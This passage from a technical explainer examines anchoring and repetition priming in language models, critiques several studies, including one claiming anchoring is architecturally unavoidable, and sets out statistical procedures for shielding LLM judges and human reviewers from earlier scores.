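The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the middle layers may be where information about the anchor moves out of its original position. The model writes its answer at the end of the prompt, so attention has to carry that information there. Once it has, restoring the original position can't help, even if only the later layers combine the anchor with what the model knows. The shift in the answer could therefore arise after the middle layers.

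The clean run also contained the anchor, and the experiment had no run with a different anchor or no anchor. A high score therefore shows that the model used the token, but not that the token pulled the answer towards the anchor. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that patching results depend on the pair of prompts, the type of corruption, the size of the patched component and the measure of behaviour.

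### Tracing a circuit

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, from June 2026, uses a better comparison. It turns 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, including the correct answer and both anchors. In the anchored prompt, a sentence about a slot machine gives one of the anchors. In the control prompt, a string of Xs of the same token length replaces that anchor, so the two prompts differ only there.

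The study measures the competition between two of the options:

m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option).

A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. When m falls by 1, the odds of the correct option against the anchor option fall by a factor of about 2.7. The table shows this factor and the change in the model's expected answer as a share of the range of options.

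| Model | Expected answer, low anchor | Expected answer, high anchor | Fall in odds, low anchor | Fall in odds, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11% | +13% | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −14% | +20% | 40 times | 1,200 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −4% | +4% | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −6% | +2% | 2.2 times | 4.1 times |

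All four models moved towards the anchor on average, but m tracked that movement more closely in some models than in others. Across questions, the rank correlation between m and the shift in the expected answer ranged from 0.75 for the Llama base model with high anchors to 0.18 for the instruction-tuned one. Most of the anchoring in the instruction-tuned model may have little to do with what the researchers traced.

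The goal was to find a circuit, a small set of connections inside the model that carries most of the effect. Patching every connection separately would take a huge number of runs, so the study uses a shortcut called attribution patching:

1. Run the control prompt and the anchored prompt, and record how much each activation differs between them.
2. Calculate the gradient of m for each activation, which is how fast m changes when that activation changes slightly.
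3. Multiply the two. If an activation rises by 0.5 and m falls by 3 for each unit of increase, the estimated effect is −1.5.
4. Rank the connections by the size of their estimated effects and keep the top few percent as the circuit.

A gradient measured at one point can be misleading because an activation's effect may level off or reverse as the activation grows. The most reliable version in the study averages the gradients at several points between the two prompts.

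To check the estimates with real patches, the researchers ran the control prompt and kept the circuit's activations, but replaced all the others with activations from the anchored run. Faithfulness is the share of the gap in m between the two runs that the circuit recovers. If m is 4 with the control prompt, 1 with the anchor and 3.7 in the patched model, faithfulness is 90%.

Circuits made up of the top 5% of connections recovered 41% to 107% of the gap, depending on the model and anchor. (A figure above 100% means the patched model overshot the control.) Random sets of the same size recovered almost nothing. Ranking connections also worked much better than ranking whole components, so the effect seems to depend more on how parts of the model pass information to one another than on a few "biased" parts.

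The circuits for low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their connections. Averaged over all circuit sizes, each worked almost as well for the other kind of anchor as for its own. But this average counts any overshoot as a perfect recovery, and large circuits dominate it. When circuits were limited to 5% of connections, using one anchor's circuit for the other recovered between 46% and 174% of the gap. Low and high anchors probably act through much of the same pathway, but the small circuits are not interchangeable.

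Circuits transferred less well between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, its own circuit recovered 92% of the gap, while the tuned version's circuit recovered 29%. The important connections were mostly in the middle and later layers in Qwen but earlier in Llama, so Huang and colleagues' result for one Llama model doesn't describe models in general.

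### What localization can explain

These patches intervene on the model, so they provide causal evidence that a correlation between an activation and an answer could not. Holding a small set of connections at their control values removed much of the anchor's effect on m, so much of the effect passes through those connections.

Every influence on a model's answer, sensible or not, passes through some circuit, so finding the circuit doesn't show whether the model uses an anchoring number as evidence, retrieves facts that fit it, or copies it. Researchers could trace the same number twice, once attributed to a slot machine and once to a reliable source. If both used the same connections, blocking them would also stop the model from using good evidence.

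Copying is a serious possibility in this study because the anchor is always one of the nine options. A model could give more probability to whichever option contains a number it has just read, without revising its estimate of the quantity. That would also explain why low and high anchors act through so much of the same pathway. If the model were revising its estimate, options close to the anchor should also gain probability, but m does not include those options.

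The number of options also changed the direction of the effect. With nine options, the instruction-tuned Qwen model's answers moved towards both anchors on 66% of the questions. With two options, they did so on only 2%, and the average answer moved away from the anchor. A circuit found with nine options may therefore not explain how the same model answers when it has two options or writes its own number.

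### Repetition in base and instruction-tuned models

Copying is easier to study with repeated words. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) tested 15 small models from five families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model labelled a series of words as "living" or "nonliving", with its earlier answers still in the context. Each target word appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances.

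The researchers measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. Repetition priming is the change in this difference from the first appearance to a later one. The table shows the change by the fourth appearance, and how much the difference changed with each extra word between appearances.

| Model | Priming, base | Priming, instruction-tuned | Change per extra word, base | Change per extra word, instruction-tuned |
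|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +5.18 | +3.78 | +0.02 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +5.59 | +3.31 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +5.52 | +2.31 | −0.03 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +5.32 | −4.14 | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | +6.89 | +2.05 | −0.03 | −0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | +5.34 | −1.63 | −0.01 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +5.04 | +3.21 | −0.04 | −0.14 |

Repetition helped every base model, and distance made no detectable difference. In most instruction-tuned models the benefit was smaller and faded with distance, and in two of them repetition lowered confidence in the correct answer. The fifteenth model, an instruction-tuned Phi-4, also showed a fading benefit. A second task, in which models completed sentences with words that had appeared earlier, gave a similar pattern, but repetition had no negative effect in any model.

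People's results fell in between. In a matched experiment, 40 participants took 648 milliseconds to classify a word the first time and 539 the fourth time. The benefit of repetition faded with distance, as in the tuned models, but never reversed.

Base models benefited from a repeated word mostly because they reused the label that had followed it before. This is closer to copying an earlier answer than to recognising the word more easily. When Ren and Wang replaced the labels in the context with "...", the benefit fell to about 15% of its usual size. With the labels hidden, the instruction-tuned models on average became less sure of the correct answer after a repetition. But a conversation in which every reply is "..." is unusual for a chat model and might confuse it for other reasons.

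The researchers also switched off the ten attention heads (units within the attention layers) whose attention to earlier appearances best predicted priming. In the base Llama model, this reduced priming from 6.89 to 2.62, while switching off ten random heads reduced it only to 6.12. In the instruction-tuned version, priming barely changed, from 2.05 to 1.97. The base model therefore depends on these heads to reuse earlier answers, while the tuned model's smaller priming effect arises in some other way.

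Ren and Wang call the base models "automatic" and the tuned ones "controlled", terms from the psychology of attention. The labels fit the pattern, but the cause may be simpler. Developers don't want chatbots to repeat themselves, and Ren and Wang acknowledge that further training may have taught the tuned models to avoid repetition in general.

Instruction tuning does not always reduce the influence of earlier text. Qwen2.5-7B was tested both here and in the circuit study. Tuning cut its repetition priming by more than half, yet the tuned version moved further towards the slot-machine numbers than the base version. The two effects must have at least partly different causes, or depend heavily on the task.

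Jhang tried to separate copying from other influences in another way, by changing the answer scale. A model that answers from 0 to 13 can't simply reuse a percentage from the prompt. In a pilot with GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the gap between high- and low-anchor answers from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. The pilot used irrelevant anchors, asked for several estimates at once, and had only four problems per condition. In a larger follow-up on probability problems, smaller scales made models reuse the prompt's numbers much less often but also made their answers less accurate, so the rate of reuse is a poor measure of how much harm the context does.

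### Is the bias unavoidable?

*Bias by Necessity* presents a mathematical argument that anchoring follows from the way language models process text. It starts from three premises:

- Attention weights are never negative, and at least one token gives some attention to an earlier one.
- Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, a rule known as causal masking.
- The output depends on both the content of the tokens and their positions.

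It concludes from these that early text has a built-in advantage, that an anchor placed before a question always influences the answer, and that exactly removing the effects of order would take an impractical amount of computation.

The first conclusion rests on a measure of how much attention each position receives in total. The proof treats this total as always larger for earlier positions, because more tokens can attend to them. That holds if later tokens attend equally to everything before them, but the premises don't require this. For example, in a sequence of three tokens, the second could attend only to itself, while the third gives 0.9 of its attention to the second and 0.1 to itself. The first position would then receive 1.0 in total and the second 1.9, even though all the rules about attention hold.

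The conclusion that the answer must depend on the anchor has a larger gap, because later layers can discard or cancel out the information that attention carries from the anchor to the question. For example, a model that answers 42 to every question can satisfy both of the proof's premises, yet no anchor will change its answer. Whether a real model discards an irrelevant number depends on what it learned in training.

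Even if the answer did depend on the anchor, it could move either towards the anchor or away from it. The paper defines anchoring as a shift towards the anchor, but its proof is meant to show only that the answer contains information about the anchor. An answer that moved away would contain just as much information.

The paper also estimates that at least 3.2 nats of information about the anchor reach the answer (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It gets this figure by multiplying 32 layers by an average attention of 0.05 and by 2 nats per layer. But an answer can't contain more information about the anchor than the anchor itself does, and the paper's experiment used two anchors per question, which allows at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Reaching 3.2 nats would take at least 25 possible anchors, each almost perfectly identifiable from the answer. The paper calls its figure an order-of-magnitude estimate,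 but it is more than four times the maximum possible, because the calculation adds up the layers as if each one supplied new information.

The third conclusion concerns order. Averaging the model's answers over every possible order of the items removes the effects of order, but it takes 120 runs for five items and more than 3.6 million for ten. According to the paper, a random sample of orders comes close with far fewer runs. By the paper's formula, 100 runs are enough for a typical error of 0.05 or less in a probability. Reordering does not remove the effect of an anchor that stays in the prompt in every order.

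The evidence comes from 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, all at least two generations old. The paper reports anchoring rates of 38% to 51% for the six models it lists. When the anchor's position varied within eight sentences of context, it had a stronger effect near the start, and a smooth curve described this pattern well. This is evidence of a position effect in those models, but a curve fitted to models that do anchor can't show that anchoring is unavoidable in every model. Ren and Wang found the reverse for repeated words in instruction-tuned models, where the words' influence faded as they became more distant.

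Two experiments with people add less support than they appear to. The theory predicted that putting an anchor before the background information instead of after it would change anchoring by 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations, and the paper reports 0.52. But its means and standard deviations for the two groups imply a difference of about 0.79, well above the predicted range. The prediction also relies on a scaling factor taken from earlier studies of human anchoring. Without that factor, the formula gives only about 0.05.

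Results from newer models most directly challenge the idea that the architecture forces a shift large enough to matter on every question. Random numbers hardly moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers on average in Jhang's experiment, and anchors typically left gpt-oss-120b's answers unchanged on facts it knew. These results rule out that idea, but they don't rule out a tiny influence, because the token probabilities may still have changed slightly in both cases. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that a model will ignore a number it has read, so the only certain way to keep the number from affecting the answer is to leave it out of the context.

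## Protecting an evaluation from anchoring and priming

Someone who runs an LLM judge can usually choose what goes into its context, so the most reliable protection is to leave out earlier scores and other material the judge does not need. Instructions that leave the material in place and tell the judge to resist it have a mixed record. The procedure has six steps:

1. List everything the judge sees.
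2. Remove what it does not need.
3. Use a fresh call for each item.
4. Randomize or counterbalance what has to stay.
5. Test for any remaining effect.
6. Test again when the model or prompt changes.

### List everything the judge sees

The list has to come from the full text of real calls, because a prompt template doesn't show what the software fills in. A revision loop might add an attempt number only from the second round onwards, so a check of first drafts would miss it. A random sample of 20 calls has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of missing a field that appears in 10% of calls. A developer can also search all the logs for digits and for words such as "score", "approved" or "failed".

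Anchors can appear in earlier turns of the conversation, file names, scored examples, or the item itself, like the ratings printed on photographs. They can also be part of the question. In *Bedre KI-modeller gir ikke automatisk bedre vurderinger*, a Norwegian commentary on why better models don't automatically judge better, Jørgensen (2026) describes a 2010 experiment with software developers. Some first considered how much they could finish in a short period, such as a week, and then estimated the remaining work. Their median estimate was 85 hours, compared with 220 hours for those who estimated directly how much work a delivery would take.

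The short period may have acted as a low anchor, although the two questions also differed in other ways. According to Jørgensen, a 2025 replication found similar anchoring in GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, which have all since been superseded. A judge prompt has the same structure if it asks whether a report contains more than three errors and then asks how many it contains.

Making the list takes little work and can't harm the judge's accuracy. But the list doesn't show which entries affect the scores, and it goes out of date as soon as someone changes the software that builds the prompt.

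### Remove what the judge does not need

For each entry, the developer can ask whether a competent examiner could apply the scoring rules without it. For example, a judge scoring an essay's clarity needs the essay and the rules, but not the author's name, the attempt number or the last score.

Removing misleading information from the prompt is the only remedy that does not depend on how the model behaves. Jørgensen also recommends removing misleading values beforehand, because other countermeasures mostly leave some of the effect in both people and models. Removal also shortens the prompt, which makes it cheaper to run.

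The main risk is removing information the judge needs. For example, a judge checking whether an answer was correct when it was written needs the date, even though it looks like harmless metadata. If people have already labelled some items, the developer can run the judge on them with and without the information to see whether removing it lowers accuracy.

An anchor is harder to remove when it is part of the work being evaluated. Cropping a printed rating out of a photograph changes the photograph, and deleting a score that a product review discusses may remove part of the review's argument. Such items have to keep the anchor through the later steps.

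### When an earlier score is useful evidence

Sometimes the earlier score is worth using. A careful examiner's score is real evidence about an essay, and throwing it away wastes information.

The judge doesn't have to see the score for the system to use it. The judge can score the essay without it, and software can then combine the two scores with the formula for weighing independent estimates given earlier. Suppose the judge gives 4.0, with a typical error of 0.5 points, and the earlier score was 3.0. If the earlier examiner was equally reliable, the combined score is 3.5. If the examiner's typical error was 1.0, the earlier score gets a weight of

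0.5² / (0.5² + 1.0²) = 0.20,

and the combined score is 3.8.

This method makes the weight explicit and keeps disagreements visible. A full-point gap between two blind scores is a good reason to have someone look at the essay. A judge that had seen the 3.0 might have answered 3.5, which would hide half the disagreement. Averaging that 3.5 with the earlier 3.0 would also count the earlier score twice.

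The developer needs some items with trusted scores to estimate the typical errors, and the formula assumes that the two sets of errors are independent. Two scores from the same model probably share mistakes, so they deserve less confidence than the formula suggests. In a revision loop, the old score also applies to an earlier draft, so it may reflect a fault that the author has since fixed.

A loop may still need to check whether the author fixed the faults. One call can receive the earlier comments, without the score, and list the faults that remain. A second call can score the new draft without seeing the comments. The comments may influence the first call, but they can't influence the score unless the second call receives the first call's list. This doubles the number of calls.

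### Use a fresh call for each item

A fresh call contains no earlier items or verdicts, so it prevents the contrast effects found in batches. However, a judge running inside a product with a memory feature or a shared conversation may still receive earlier material.

The extra cost of separate calls depends on the length of the items. If the scoring rules take up 1,000 tokens and each of 30 items takes up 300, a single batch uses 10,000 input tokens and 30 separate calls use 39,000. With items of 3,000 tokens, the totals are 91,000 and 120,000, so separate calls use only about a third more. Some providers also charge less when many calls begin with the same text.

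The same reasoning applies when a judge gives one item several scores. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's study of essay judges, but scoring five criteria this way takes five calls per essay.

Besides costing less, scoring items in batches lets the judge compare them. A judge that sees one item at a time has nothing to compare it with, and may give almost everything the same score. A fixed set of scored examples can give the judge the same standard for every item, though the examples may raise or lower all the scores together. If the purpose is to rank items, it may be better to let the judge compare them directly and control for order effects.

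### Randomize or counterbalance what must stay

Random order stops the same item from always following the strongest one. Across many items and orders, it turns a consistent advantage into noise. It helps much less with a single decision, because a student whose essay happens to follow an excellent one is still at a disadvantage, even if a different student was in that position last week.

Counterbalancing gives every item each position in turn. With a pair, the judge sees both orders. Four items have 24 possible orders, but four of them are enough to balance both the positions and the immediate neighbours:

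| Call | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each item appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others exactly once. The second condition matters because Li and Ding found that a judge's previous verdict influenced the next one. The developer then averages the four scores for each item.

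Counterbalancing four items takes four calls, the same number as judging each item alone, and every call is longer. It therefore makes sense only when the task needs a comparison. It also doesn't correct any bias from a line that appears in all four prompts, such as "average score so far: 3.2".

### Remedies that leave the anchor in place

When an anchor has to stay in the context, the usual remedy is to add an instruction. Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested several such instructions on questions from a game in which players predict future events. One question was what the temperature in Ottawa would be at 1 p.m. on a Sunday. Every prompt included the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F. The anchor was another player's prediction, either 60°F or 76°F.

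GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered 12 questions of this kind 30 times with each anchor. The table shows the average anchoring index, calculated from the published differences between the answers.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

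None of the four instructions clearly helped. The study tested whether each difference between high- and low-anchor answers was zero, but didn't directly test whether an instruction changed that difference, so the small changes in the table could be due to chance. The instruction to ignore the prediction also described it as an expert's answer, which may have made it more persuasive.

The models had no weather forecast, so using the prediction was not obviously a mistake. But a model that followed the instruction to ignore the prediction should have had an index near zero. Both models are now old, but Jhang cites a 2026 version of Lou and Sun's work as finding that anchoring in stronger GPT models also persisted despite chain of thought and instructions to ignore the anchor.

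Lou and Sun had more success with a fifth remedy, which put both predictions in the prompt. On eight of the 12 questions, GPT-4's answer without the predictions lay between them, and its answer with both was almost the same. For Ottawa, it answered 68 without a prediction and 68.5 on average with both. On the other four questions, its answers with both predictions were still well away from its answers without them, and one rose from 6 to 10.

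The success is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4's answer of 68 without a prediction matched last Sunday's temperature, itself a possible anchor, and 68 is also halfway between the two predictions. The remedy is also hard to use with a judge, because the developer has to know the score the judge would give on its own to choose scores on either side of it. A single call without any earlier score provides that more cheaply.

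A warning can also describe the bias in general terms. *Cognitive Mirrors*, an October 2026 paper by Zaynab Shahid, tested a warning that named the bias, defined it and told the model to resist it, according to Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026). Three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B) answered ten anchoring questions with and without the warning. Estimates after a high anchor were on average 1.9 times those after a low one without the warning, and 1.6 times with it (p = 0.15).

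Everything-PR concludes that a warning barely changes the output. That fits Shahid's test of framing, where describing a choice as a gain raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points without a warning and 54 with one. For anchoring, a warning's effect is uncertain. The drop from 1.9 to 1.6 removes about a quarter of the anchoring effect on a logarithmic scale, but ten questions are too few to tell whether that reduction is real.

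A specific warning may work better than a general one. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and revision metadata, the instruction protected most of its correct labels on real messages, but it didn't reduce the average drop in the score of a summary. The instruction is worth trying because it takes only a line or two. It can also change the scores of items that have no anchor, as it did for that summary, so a developer has to test it with and without an anchor.

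#### Longer reasoning

More reasoning is a more expensive remedy. Kraishan tested it in October 2026 with five management scenarios for each of six biases. The test used seven models from four families and compared results with and without reasoning within each family. The reasoning models ran with limits of up to 8,192 tokens.

Reasoning did not make the models less biased. Averaged over all six biases, bias was 0.031 higher with reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). No model's bias fell reliably as it reasoned for longer, and the separate test for anchoring showed no reliable trend either.

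The best evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, because it was the only model whose reasoning grew substantially with the limit. It used no reasoning tokens at the lowest setting and an average of 620 at the highest. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model often ignored the limit and reasoned at every setting, so neither can be compared with and without reasoning. The results provide little evidence about much longer reasoning, and five anchoring questions may be too few to detect a modest benefit.

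Restating the numbers in the prompt, the other remedy in Kraishan's study, lowered the average anchoring score by 0.015 from 0.163, a reduction that fell just short of significance. On a scale with 11 options, this would reduce a shift of about 1.6 options by 0.15 of an option. The score fell for five of the seven models. Even if the reduction is real, it removes less than a tenth of the effect.

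Switching to a larger judge doesn't reliably help either. In *The Bias is in the Details*, which covers 45 models and eight biases, having more than 32 billion parameters reduced bias in only 39.5% of cases. Assigning the judge a personality helped some older models but not others, and asking for five weighted estimates did not reliably reduce anchoring in Jhang's experiment. A developer who can't remove an anchor can combine a specific warning with one of these methods, but has to measure the result on that judge.

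### Test the remaining effect

An audit measures how far the remaining material moves the scores. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a revision loop can safely show its judge the earlier score could have the judge score each of 40 texts five times without an earlier score and five times with a random one, or 400 calls in total. The random scores should cover the same range as those in the real loop, and the calls should run in shuffled order.

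For each text, the developer subtracts the average score without the earlier score from the average with it. This gives 40 differences, one per text, because repeated calls on a text are not independent evidence about other texts. Suppose their mean is −0.30 and their standard deviation is 0.60. The standard error is

0.60 / √40 = 0.095.

For 40 texts, a 95% interval extends about 2.02 standard errors either side of the mean, so it runs from −0.49 to −0.11.

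The interval excludes zero, so the earlier score lowers the judge's scores on average for texts like these. A developer who only has to decide whether to delete the line does not need to also test an unrelated number, which would take another 200 calls.

#### If the pass mark is nearby

The interval describes the average shift, and individual texts can shift by much more. Part of the 0.60 standard deviation of the differences is noise between calls. If single scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.5, this noise adds 2 × 0.5² / 5 = 0.10 to the variance of each difference. Subtracting it from 0.60² leaves 0.26, so the true shifts have a standard deviation of about 0.51. If they follow a normal distribution, around 28% of texts score higher with the earlier score present, even though the average falls.

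The next table applies these figures to a pass mark of 4.0, assuming the shift is the same size whatever the text's usual score. It compares the averages the judge would give over many calls.

| Usual average score | Verdict without the earlier score | Chance that the earlier score reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Fail | 6% |
| 3.8 | Fail | 16% |
| 4.2 | Pass | 58% |
| 4.5 | Pass | 35% |
| 4.8 | Pass | 16% |

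If nearly all the texts score below 3 or close to 5, the shift will change few decisions. If many score between 4.0 and 4.5, the earlier score will cause many false rejections, and the developer should remove it. If the earlier score is used elsewhere in the loop, one call can write feedback with it, and a separate call can decide without it whether the text passes.

Lowering the pass mark to 3.7 to offset an average shift of −0.30 works badly because it leaves the variation between texts. A text that usually scores 4.2 would still fail 35% of the time, and a text that usually scores 3.8, which ought to fail, would pass 35% of the time instead of 16%.

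The developer should also count how many texts pass with and without the earlier score. Suppose 28 of the 40 texts pass without it and 22 pass with it, with nine changing from pass to fail and three from fail to pass. The acceptance rate falls by 15 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −31 to +1. The same audit can therefore show clearly that scores fall but leave the effect on acceptance uncertain. If decisions changed at the same rates, narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take about 107 texts, or 1,070 calls.

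#### If the average shift is close to zero

A small average shift doesn't prove that the judge is safe. If the mean had been −0.05 with the same spread, the interval would run from −0.24 to 0.14, which still includes a drop large enough to matter near a pass mark. The developer should decide in advance how large a shift is acceptable and check that the whole interval falls within that limit. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either side of the mean would take about 140 texts, or 1,400 calls.

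The audit is a minor expense for a judge that makes thousands of decisions a day, but it costs more than the job itself if the judge will only score 50 essays once. In that case, it makes more sense to remove the earlier scores and use separate calls without further testing.

### Test again after a change

An audit's results apply only to the combination of model, prompt and type of text that was tested. When Shahriar and colleagues showed eight models an earlier security verdict, six moved towards it and GPT 5.2 moved away, so a new model may not shift in the same direction as the old one. Changes to the scoring rules, the scale or the metadata also call for a new test. Because providers can update a model without changing its name, a regular check is useful even when the evaluation's developer has changed nothing.

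The full audit may be too expensive to repeat after every edit. A smaller audit, with 20 texts and two calls per text in each condition, needs 80 calls. Under the same noise assumptions, its interval would extend about 0.33 points either side of the mean. It could catch a very large shift but would miss a shift of 0.30 points more often than not.

An apparent improvement between two audits could be due to chance. Suppose the shift was −0.30 with the old prompt and is −0.10 with the new one. If each audit used a different set of 40 texts with the same spread, the interval for the improvement of 0.20 would run from about −0.07 to 0.47, which includes zero. Using the same texts in both audits usually gives a more precise comparison, because the developer can calculate the improvement for each text.

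A developer who keeps editing the prompt until the same 40 texts pass may end up with a prompt that works only on them. Testing the final prompt on a second set of texts, kept aside until then, guards against this.

### Human reviewers who see the judge's verdict

A human reviewer who has already seen a model's judgement is not an independent check on it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomized trial from October 2026 in which 50 professional analysts worked with an Anthropic AI agent. A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

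A bare score may persuade people less than an agent that argues its case, but in both situations the precaution is for reviewers to record their own verdict before seeing the judge's. This matters most when the reviewers' labels are used to measure the judge's accuracy, because labels influenced by the judge make it look more accurate than it is. Blind review takes longer because the reviewer has to assess the whole item instead of confirming a verdict. If there isn't time to review every item this way, blind review of a random sample still gives a fair estimate of how often the judge and the reviewers agree.
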